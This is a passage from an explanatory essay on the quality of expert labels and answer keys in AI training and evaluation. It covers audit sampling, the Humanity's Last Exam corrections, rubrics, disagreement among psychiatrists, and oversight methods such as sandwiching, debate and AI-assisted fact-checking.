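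The pharmacist can find at most 100 errors by checking implausible claims or answers on which raters split. A random sample of 500 would contain only about 20 errors, but about 10 of those would be believable mistakes that raters share, which the other two methods would miss.

The random sample is also the only one that gives an estimate of the overall error rate. With 20 errors in 500 labels, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 6.1%. If the pharmacist found 100 errors among 500 implausible claims, that 20% would apply only to implausible claims. A developer who wants to both fix labels and measure their accuracy needs a targeted check and an audit sample, a set of items drawn at random for specialists to relabel.

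Measures of how split a vote is, such as those from Snapshot Serengeti, make it easy to find disputed items. A developer can also look for items on which AI models disagree with the existing label. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image classifiers. Other people had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images from scratch, and by their labels 11.1% of the original labels were wrong.

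If an overall share π of the labels is wrong, and a specialist reviews a share f of the images and finds that a share θ of those are wrong, then the share of all the errors that the specialist finds is

c = fθ / π

Here is how two of Guo's selection rules do by this formula:

| Images to review | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One classifier disagreed with the label** | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
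| **All 66 classifiers disagreed with the label** | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

The strict rule wastes little of the specialist's time but misses nearly four-fifths of the errors. It still does better than picking 3.8% of the images at random, which would have included only 3.8% of the errors.

The exact figures depend on which relabelling we trust. A second relabelling agreed with the first on whether a label was right for only 86% of the images, and using it changes the strict rule's figure from 61% to 69%. The classifiers were also trained on ImageNet's own labels. If the original labellers made the same mistake often enough, the classifiers probably learned it too, and their predictions would match the wrong label.

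### When the specialist makes mistakes

An audit sample gives the right error rate only if the specialist's decisions are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when they aren't. Suppose a model is right with probability θ, and the reviewer approves a share s of its correct answers and a share a of its wrong ones. The share of answers that the reviewer approves is

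r = sθ + a(1 − θ)

The experts who reviewed teaching assessments for EduPanel caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs, so their approval rate is 0.90 for correct answers (s) and 0.56 for wrong ones (a). At those rates, they would approve 88% of the answers from a model that was right 95% of the time and 80% from a model that was right 70% of the time, so a real difference of 25 percentage points would appear as about 8.5.

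A larger sample doesn't fix this, but a developer who knows s and a can work backwards:

θ = (r − a) / (s − a)

For the first model this gives (0.883 − 0.56) / 0.34 = 0.95, which is correct. The developer can estimate s and a by mixing items with known answers into the specialist's reviews. This also works for specialists too sure of themselves to say when they might be mistaken.

### How good are answer keys that experts write?

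Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, such as how to translate an inscription on a Roman tombstone. Nearly 1,000 people wrote them, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. In *HLE-Verified*, a team from the Chinese company Alibaba checked every question. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions into three groups:

| Result | Questions | Share |
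|---|---|---|
| **Certified without changes** | 668 | 27% |
| **Certified after revision** | 1,143 | 46% |
| **Still uncertain** | 689 | 28% |

In the first stage, outside experts judged whether the question, the answer and the written explanation were sound. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then considered all this evidence and passed a question only if they found no fault with its wording or answer.

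In the second stage, two outside teams independently proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and AI models suggested repairs too. Internal experts chose or combined the proposals. Each repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test.

One medical question described a patient with complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key gave the location of the damage as the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve begins.

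Many repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the 73% figure is not the share of original keys that were wrong. The team lacked the right specialist for some of the 689 uncertain questions, so an expert in another field might settle those easily.

The scores give a rough idea of how many questions had a more serious fault:

| | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
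|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The last two columns cover only text questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those and 10.0 points overall, so they must make up about 26% of the text questions. The other models' scores give similar figures.

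Zhai and colleagues put the average gain at 7–10 points, and the seven models in their table gained between 7.8 and 11.5. The faulty questions had made every model look worse than it was, but the order of the seven stayed the same apart from one tie. Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8.

Alibaba makes the Qwen models, so the team was correcting an exam that its own company's models take. There is no sign that this helped Qwen, since Qwen3-Max's gain of 8.2 points was among the smaller ones. More likely, the method favoured AI models in general. The team might recheck an answer key that most models disagreed with, but a wrong key that models agreed with would attract less attention. Reviewers who saw the models' answers may also have found them persuasive.

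Zhai and colleagues reduced this risk by treating the models' answers only as supporting evidence and leaving the decisions to experts. To measure the risk, other specialists could solve a random sample of the revised questions without seeing the answer key or any model's answer.

### Other audits of the same exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the exam's makers checked its questions. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions, and discussed any apparent errors with the question's author and the auditors until they agreed. After a first round of corrections, they estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public questions. If that estimate comes from the second sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%.

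FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked only the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published evidence conflicted with about 29% of them, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers had several reviewers check a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, and put the figure at about 18%.

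All of these auditors had a stake in the result. The exam's makers had a reputation to protect, and FutureHouse and Alibaba both build systems that would score better with a corrected key. The auditors also counted different things on different sets of questions. But even the lowest estimate means that about one question in seven was open to serious dispute, which would make a score of 90% on the exam hard to interpret.

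Wrong answer keys got through partly because reviewers did not have to verify each solution in full, but the way the makers selected questions probably matters more. They kept a question only if leading models failed it, and a model will nearly always fail a question whose key is wrong. People made over 70,000 attempts to write questions, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key, and the models failed all of those, then 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%, would have wrong keys.

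The real share is unknown, and many attempts were probably new versions of the same question. But Guo found the same effect in photographs. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, only 11% were hard images of a single object with a correct label. Many of the others had the wrong label. Specialists therefore need to check the answer keys more carefully than usual when a developer collects difficult questions by keeping the ones that models fail.

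### Should specialists vote or discuss?

Humanity's Last Exam also reports that if a single objection had been enough to count a question as disputed, the disputed share of biology, chemistry and health questions would have risen from 18% to 25%. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others didn't, such as a decades-old paper, which showed that the answer was right after all. That reviewer would have had only one vote among several, but the others could read the paper and change their minds if they discussed the question.

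Adjudication means settling a disputed label by further review or discussion among specialists. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) compares it with voting. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, which doctors grade from photographs. Ophthalmologists graded the images independently, and the researchers took the majority grade. Retinal specialists, who have further training in this part of the eye, graded the same images and discussed their differences until they agreed.

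Judged against the specialists' agreed grades, the ophthalmologists' majority vote caught 83.8% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, missing about one in six. It correctly cleared 98.1% of the images without disease that severe.

Voting and discussion gave different grades for 193 images. In 36% of these, the vote had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In another 20%, the problem was an artefact, such as a mark on the image that looks like disease. One doctor can point out these details to another. If two of three doctors overlook a small red dot, a vote discards the third doctor's observation, but in a discussion all three can look at the dot again.

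The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because the people who discussed the images were also more specialised than those who voted. The specialists' agreed grades were the standard, so any mistake in them would count against the ophthalmologists. For a cleaner test, researchers could record the majority vote of one group of specialists before they discuss the images, then compare both that vote and their agreed grades with a later examination of the patient.

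Adjudication takes several specialists' time for each item, so it makes most sense for a small set of labels that a developer will reuse many times. Krause and colleagues tuned their AI system with a small number of adjudicated images and also used sharper images. The system's score for separating moderate or worse disease from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.934 to 0.986.

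### Specialists who write the marking scheme

A specialist's judgement of one answer applies only to that answer, so when the model changes, its new answers need new judgements. A specialist can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for marking any answer to the same question. Someone with much less knowledge, or an AI rater, can then apply it.

For the question about simvastatin and clarithromycin, a pharmacist might write:

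| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Says not to take the two drugs together** | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Tells the patient to speak to the prescriber first** | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Has a warm tone** | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Says that the combination is safe** | −10 | 0 | −10 |

An answer can earn at most 18 points, so A scores 16/18, or 89%, and B scores −8/18, or −44%. The untrained rater who preferred B for its warmth could fill in this table correctly, because each line only requires checking what the answer says. The pharmacist has also decided in advance that warmth counts for much less than the warning.

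OpenAI's HealthBench uses this approach on a large scale. Arora and colleagues (2025) had 262 physicians write rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 different criteria in all. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the model GPT-4.1 checks which ones an answer meets.

Arora and colleagues tested whether an AI rater, GPT-4.1, applies the criteria as physicians do by comparing its decisions with theirs on 34 general criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, on a measure that gives equal weight to the criteria an answer met and those it didn't. In five of the seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' decisions better than the average physician did.

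This is good evidence that an AI rater can take over the marking, but the score is well below 1, and physicians disagreed with each other about as much as the AI rater disagreed with them. Some criteria must still need judgement, such as whether an answer asks for enough context. The test also covered only the general criteria, so it provides little direct evidence about the thousands written for particular conversations, though many of those require a specific fact and may be easier to check.

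Rubrics can also provide the reward in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) had AI models write a rubric for each question and then trained another model to score well on it. This worked better on HealthBench than training on a single overall mark from an AI rater. The rubrics were more useful when the model writing them had a reference answer than when it relied on its own knowledge. So the specialist's knowledge still matters, even if someone else turns it into criteria.

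A rubric covers only the mistakes and omissions that its author thought of. An answer that gives the right warning about simvastatin but recommends a dangerous dose of another drug would get full marks for the warning and no penalty for the dose. eBird's filters have the same weakness, but it is more serious in training, because training on a rubric rewards the model only for meeting the listed criteria. A pharmacist should therefore read a random sample of the high-scoring answers without the rubric and add a criterion for each new kind of mistake.

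An error in the rubric also does more damage than an error in one label. If the pharmacist wrongly listed fluvastatin as unsafe with clarithromycin, every rater who followed the rubric would mark down correct answers, and checking whether the raters agreed would not reveal the mistake. Before a developer uses a rubric thousands of times, it is worth having a second specialist answer the question independently and compare that answer with the rubric.

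## What if the specialists disagree?

Two psychiatrists may score a chatbot's reply to someone in distress very differently. No reference book can settle their disagreement, as one would for two pharmacists advising on whether to take simvastatin with clarithromycin. A developer then has to find out whether either psychiatrist made a mistake and, if neither did, decide what to put in the training data.

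### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the marking scheme together for 90 minutes. Each then scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

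The specialists' intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits, to 0.295 for active listening. Anything below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. Disagreement was greatest on replies about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where scores differed from the panel's mean by almost 0.6 points on average. It was smallest on ADHD, at 0.46 points.

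The psychiatrists also differed in steady ways, and in interviews afterwards each described a different priority:

| | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main concern** | Avoiding direct harm | Keeping people engaged so that they seek help | Cultural context |
| **Average score for boundaries** | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| **Average score for empathy** | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
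| **Average score for severity of harm** | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |

The largest gap, 1.69 points, was on boundaries. C gave 92% of the replies a 2 and gave high marks only to those that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that each psychiatrist followed a coherent clinical approach, and that the disagreement isn't measurement error.

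The interviews support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. In the marking scheme, a 2 for boundaries means the reply has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly suggests seeing a doctor fits half of each description, so A and C could both have been following the form. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, a 2026 paper whose raters also disagreed, recommends using fewer labels and phrasing them as conditions people can check. If the disclaimer and the referral had been separate questions, A and C might have agreed on what each reply contained and differed only on how much a disclaimer matters.

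The scheme gives a 5 to replies with no foreseeable harm, but Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more harm. If the psychiatrists followed the scheme, C saw less harm than the others did, which doesn't fit the description of C as the strictest judge throughout.

The study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it can't separate the effect of the approach from that of the person. All three trained in the United States, and Jafari and colleagues call for other panels to repeat the work. The psychiatrists also judged isolated replies without knowing the user's age, history or access to care. B pointed out that two raters might imagine different patients, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information. The low correlations may also partly reflect how similar the replies were, because this statistic falls when the replies being rated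 differ little.

A much larger study suggests that these three psychiatrists aren't unusual in disagreeing. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Nordgaard, 2026), 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnosed written cases. Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. But this study had reference diagnoses, which 66% of the doctors' answers matched, so the researchers could count some of the disagreement as error.

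### Why the agreement figures can't be compared

Specialists in other fields appear to agree more. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, experts compared a model's work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, with a human professional's. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They estimate that other researchers would match the expert label on 77% of the 92 pairs in their benchmark.

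Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business ideas based on patents. When experts rescored some ideas about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point. That percentage could come from as few as eight scores, so it is a very rough guide.

| | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
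| **Jafari and colleagues** | Share of variation in scores that comes from the replies | 0.087–0.295 |
| **Patwardhan and colleagues** | Agreement on which of two pieces of work is better, with half credit if only one expert calls a tie | 71% |
| **Baig and colleagues** | Match with expert labels on selected pairs | 77% |
| **Lin and colleagues** | Exact match with the same expert's earlier score | 37.5% |

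The 77% applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear. They kept a pair if the researcher who labeled it was still strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague, and had scored them at least two points apart. Before discussion or filtering, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. They also had to estimate the 77% by comparing scores that sometimes came from two different people, one for each proposal. A more common method gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

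Percent agreement also includes agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for. The two reviewers for *DelegationBench* (2026) agreed on whether an AI agent's action was correct in 95.5% of cases, but kappa was only 0.17 because both called nearly every action correct. The human raters in *Historical Backtesting* agreed on only 41–44% of labels, yet their kappa was also 0.17 because chance alone would have produced only about 30% agreement.

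In GDPval, two experts choosing at random would agree half the time if neither called a tie. If each independently chose the human's work 80% of the time, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). This helps explain why Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement for weaker models, whose work lost to the human's more often.

The same specialists can also show different levels of agreement when they score replies than when they choose between them. If A gave every reply half a point more than C, their intraclass correlation would fall, but they would still choose the same reply from any pair. A developer who collects preference labels should measure agreement on preferences, because agreement on scores may be misleadingly low.

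### Finding out why they disagree

A developer can run four tests to separate mistakes from differences in standards. The tests should use a random sample of items. If they use only items on which raters disagreed, raters will probably disagree less the second time just because some of the original disagreement was due to chance.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **The same raters score the items again a few weeks later, without seeing their first scores** | They contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other | Random variation, which more ratings can average out |
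| **Raters receive missing information, such as the user's history** | They move closer together | The original item was incomplete |
| **Raters discuss the items, then score them again privately** | They move closer together and can say what changed their minds | Someone had misread something or lacked a fact |
| **Researchers measure each rater's leaning on half of the items and use it to predict the other half** | The predictions work | Raters hold different beliefs or apply different standards |

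Rerating shows how much disagreement there is left to explain. Suppose each rater has a settled preference on every pair but records the opposite 10% of the time. A rater will then repeat their own choice 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and two raters with identical preferences will also agree 82% of the time. If they agree only 71% of the time, and their settled preferences differ on a share d of the pairs, then

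0.82(1 − d) + 0.18d = 0.71

so d is about 17%. If each rater repeated their own choices only 71% of the time, random variation could explain all the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues can't make this calculation because their psychiatrists scored each reply once.

Extra information can have a large effect on raters' judgements. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), reviewers chose between two options in long tasks and then learned the outcome. Afterwards, 170 of their 172 clear judgements matched the benchmark's label. But knowing the outcome can make a choice look obvious. A fairer test would give some raters facts that were available when the choice had to be made, and have other raters score the items again without those facts. Any extra change among the raters who received the facts would then be due to the information.

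Discussion can reveal several causes at once. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' conversations and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| **Someone misread the proposal** | 17% |
| **Both found the text confusing** | 6% |
| **It was unclear how well the proposal answered the prompt** | 5% |
| **Someone didn't know about earlier research** | 9% |
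| **They had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise** | 23% |
| **They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently** | 21% |
| **Other** | 19% |

The first four causes account for 37% of the disagreements, and clearer text, better instructions or more careful reading might prevent many of these. Experiments could settle some of the 23% that concerned facts. Only the 21% about how to weigh the criteria look like differences in values. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, so haste may explain some of the misreadings.

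People can also converge because one of them gives in. To check for this, researchers can compare the new scores with those of people who weren't in the conversation, as Baig and colleagues did. Agreement between researchers from different pairs fell from 53% before discussion to 49% afterwards. It rose only among judgements that researchers were strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%. That gain is uncertain because the 68% is based on 65 comparisons, but talking may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions others would share.

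The last test needs the most careful interpretation, because a rater can lean consistently toward a wrong answer, like the one who is sure that clarithromycin is harmless. Nordgaard found that doctors' disagreements also followed patterns, such as diagnosing schizophrenia as obsessive-compulsive disorder, and those answers were wrong according to the reference diagnoses.

A developer should therefore ask raters what evidence would change their minds. A and C may partly disagree about a fact, which is whether reminders that a chatbot isn't a professional keep people from relying on it too much or drive them away. A developer could test this by showing reminders to a random half of users and measuring both effects. If A and C accepted the results and still disagreed, they would be disagreeing about how much of one harm to risk to prevent the other.

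### Four ways to use the labels

Averaging is the easiest response, and it works well against random variation. If r is the intraclass correlation for one rater, the figure for the average of k similar raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the psychiatrists' scores overall, averaging three raters raises reliability from 0.27 to 0.53, and averaging nine would raise it to about 0.77. The same guideline calls anything above 0.75 excellent, but reaching that level for boundaries alone would take 32 psychiatrists.

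A reliable average can still describe a reply badly. If A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which in the marking scheme means a partial disclaimer and slightly over-directive advice, even if neither psychiatrist saw either of those in the reply. The average also depends on whom the developer hires, since two people like A and one like C would produce 3.3, and the opposite mix 2.7. In TASTE, averaging two partners' pre-discussion scores didn't improve agreement with other researchers.

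Adjudication can correct the misreadings and missing facts that averaging leaves in. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would help their psychiatrists, because one would have to abandon a clinical philosophy and the result might be a false consensus. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." These are good reasons not to force a final answer, but discussion may still help. The psychiatrists had practised on other examples and never discussed the replies that later divided them. A short conversation might have revealed that they were using a 2 for boundaries to mean two different things.

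Developers can also keep the full distribution of labels, for example by recording that 60% of specialists preferred the reply with a reminder. This shows which questions are contested, and Jafari and colleagues suggest sending those to a human or making the model more cautious. But a cautious model that quickly refers people elsewhere may end a conversation that was helping them. A distribution from three raters is very coarse, and it mixes mistakes with reasonable disagreements.

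Keeping the specialists' disagreement in the data doesn't guarantee that the trained model will reflect it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference for including the reminder gives a reward gap of 0.41. Suppose a model starts by including the reminder half the time, and training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(10 × reward) before rescaling. The model will then include the reminder about 98% of the time, even though the dataset accurately recorded a 40% preference for leaving it out.

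The fourth option is to model each school of thought separately. Jafari and colleagues propose asking specialists to declare their approach before rating. A crisis hotline could then choose the approach that suits its users, and a developer could see what specialists from each school would recommend instead of mixing their recommendations. Lin and colleagues also favour representing several expert perspectives.

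This needs enough specialists in each school to tell a shared approach from one person's habits. Specialists' descriptions of their own approach may not be enough. When Lin and colleagues tried to make a small language model imitate each of nine experts, adding an expert's stated criteria made its predictions less accurate for seven of them. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, was weak and the editing method was designed mainly for facts, so this is only modest evidence that people don't score the way they say they do. A better test of a school is whether its model predicts the ratings of a new specialist who declares the same approach. Even if it does, someone has to choose which school a general-purpose chatbot should follow when it has little information about the user.

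The best way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. Averaging suits random variation, and adjudication suits errors that discussion can expose. If the specialists still disagree, a developer should keep each one's ratings and reasons separate and disclose which approach the model follows.

Two botanists who disagree about a sedge in a photograph can collect the plant and examine it under a microscope, and the result doesn't depend on how much either of them values caution. Some disputes about names are about where to draw the line between species, but once botanists agree on that line, they can check the name against the plant. For a reply to someone with suicidal thoughts, later evidence might show whether similar replies led people to seek help, but specialists could still disagree about how to weigh that benefit against any harms. If developers keep the original replies, scores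 and reasons, they can correct factual mistakes when such evidence arrives without erasing the disagreement about values.

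## Can AI help people judge answers they could not judge alone?

Specialists have little time, and a current AI model can often answer questions about a subject better than the rater judging another model's answer. A rater who can't tell whether simvastatin is safe with clarithromycin could ask an AI assistant. But the assistant will sometimes be wrong, so the rater has to decide when to believe it, still without knowing any pharmacology.

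### The sandwiching test

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, which tests whether people can get reliable work from an AI that knows more than they do. The model is in the middle of the sandwich, more capable than the participants but less capable than a group of experts. With drug questions, it would go like this:

1. People without medical training question a chatbot about drug combinations in any way they like. They can't ask a clinician or read medical literature.
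2. They stop when they are confident that their answers are right.
3. Pharmacists mark the answers.

The pharmacists take no part until the end, so the participants are in the same position as people judging answers that no expert can check.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using published answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions and questions about 5,000-word stories that they had only five minutes to read. They could chat freely with an early Anthropic model.

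| | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| **One person alone** | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| **Model alone, best method** | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| **One person with the model** | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| **Combined vote, people alone** | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| **Combined vote, people with the model** | 78.0% | 86.0% |

Assisted people beat the model by about 10 percentage points. Compared with their own unaided scores, individuals gained 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the reading questions. The largest gain was 36 points, for the combined vote on the reading questions.

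These figures come from four people per task and 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group whose unaided scores were far higher than the others'. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do in the situation the test imitates. The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

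Participants described some sensible ways to question the model, such as asking for facts before asking for an answer, and asking about each option in a fresh conversation. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. People probably ask more about hard questions, so the extra messages may not have caused the errors. Still, Recchia and colleagues suggest that the much simpler strategy of answering when you know and otherwise copying the model could explain some of the gain.

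We can check this roughly. By the know-or-guess calculation used for GPQA, an unaided score of 57.2% means that people know about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. Someone who used their own answer for the 43% and copied the model on the rest would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

or almost exactly what assisted people scored. This assumes that the model does equally well on questions people can't answer, which is generous. But it shows that people can beat the model without being able to tell when it is wrong. The advantage will shrink as models learn the things that people now know and they don't.

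Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, in which people knew the model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, some with research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

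These results suggest that help of any form should be held to a stricter standard, under which assisted raters must beat the model's own score as well as their unaided score. A rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time already scores 75%.

Help may work better when each decision is small. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, had an AI turn a vague request for a website into a series of simple choices, which users could also answer with "don't know" or "don't care". With GPT-5, the final specification met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. But another model simulated most of the users, and an AI rater did most of the marking. The task was also easier than spotting a false claim about a drug, because users had to explain what they wanted, not check facts.

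### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that a rater who couldn't find the flaw in an answer will recognise it when the opposing model points it out. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 507 people. The questions covered ten areas of science and technology that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

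People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, it did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. A weighted vote among several people who had read a debate did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate clearly helped, but people had started below the 50% they would get by guessing. I infer from the percentages that about 92 people judged the debates alone, which would put the 95% confidence interval for 57.6% at about 47% to 67%. I would not want to train a medical model on labels of that quality.

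An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than with a single adviser. Their accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 78.5% for AI raters playing similar people.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI raters weaker than the debaters. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for debate on subjects with verifiable answers, and an AI critic also helped in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment. A developer therefore needs to test debate with the raters and subject it is meant for.

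### Sending people only the doubtful items

A developer can also divide the labelling between people and an AI rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

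Their AI rater split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. They used the most common verdict as the label and the share of valid runs that gave it as the AI's confidence. They also had 475 people from an online recruitment site check the sentences, with about five ratings per sentence.

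| Who labelled the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| **One person** | 75.1% |
| **Majority vote of people** | 80.6% |
| **AI** | 87.7% |
| **AI, with people labelling the 280 doubtful sentences** | 89.3% |
| **The same, but people saw evidence that the AI had found** | 91.3% |

The doubtful sentences were those the AI labelled with 62% confidence or less. The AI labelled 60.5% of these correctly (about 169), while the people's majority vote was correct on 71.3% (about 200). Those 31 extra correct labels account for the rise in overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they found different sentences difficult, so it made sense to use their votes where the AI was unsure.

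The method depends on the AI's confidence score falling when the AI is likely to be wrong. If the AI rater is 99% confident that clarithromycin is safe with simvastatin, which it is not, no person will see that answer. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

### Why showing the verdict caused over-reliance

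The researchers tried nine ways of presenting the AI's work and compared them with no help. Here are the results for individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| **Search results and quotations** | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| **Those plus the AI's reasoning and verdict** | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

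I calculated the 45% from the other figures. Raters who saw the verdict and reasoning did best when the AI was right, but they gave up many correct judgements when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, trusting advice more than its accuracy justifies.

Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also made people do worse when the AI was wrong. The score on these sentences was never above about 62%, and the researchers told raters what it meant. Even so, a busy rater can accept a verdict and a score without checking, whereas they have to read quotations and decide what they imply. Quotations can also help when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. For the simvastatin question, a rater could read the medicines regulator's warning and ignore a mistaken verdict underneath it.

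This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test what raters were thinking. Warnings that the AI could be wrong didn't prevent the problem. Neither did a bonus equal to an hour's pay for raters who got at least 80% right.

Whether to show the full output depends on how often the AI is right. By the figures above, showing it adds about 15 points when the AI is right and subtracts about 16 when the AI is wrong, so it helps only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right on 60.5% of the doubtful sentences, so the gain there was too small to distinguish from chance. Showing the full output would help more on the other sentences, but for those the developer can simply use the AI's label.

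The researchers also tried a short debate, showing raters one argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". Raters didn't over-rely on either, but their accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of all the conditions. They had about twice as much to read as in the next longest condition, and many may have ignored it.

### Why the help stopped working

When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, individual raters scored 74.1% without help. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output with a confidence score reduced their accuracy to 70.0%.

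A practised rater can find much of the same evidence alone, so the assistant helps less when it is right. When it is wrong, it can also mislead the rater on more answers they would otherwise have judged correctly. An assistant that is right 60.5% of the time may be useful to a beginner but harmful to someone who is right 74% of the time. Some of the improvement may also have come from better raters being more likely to return.

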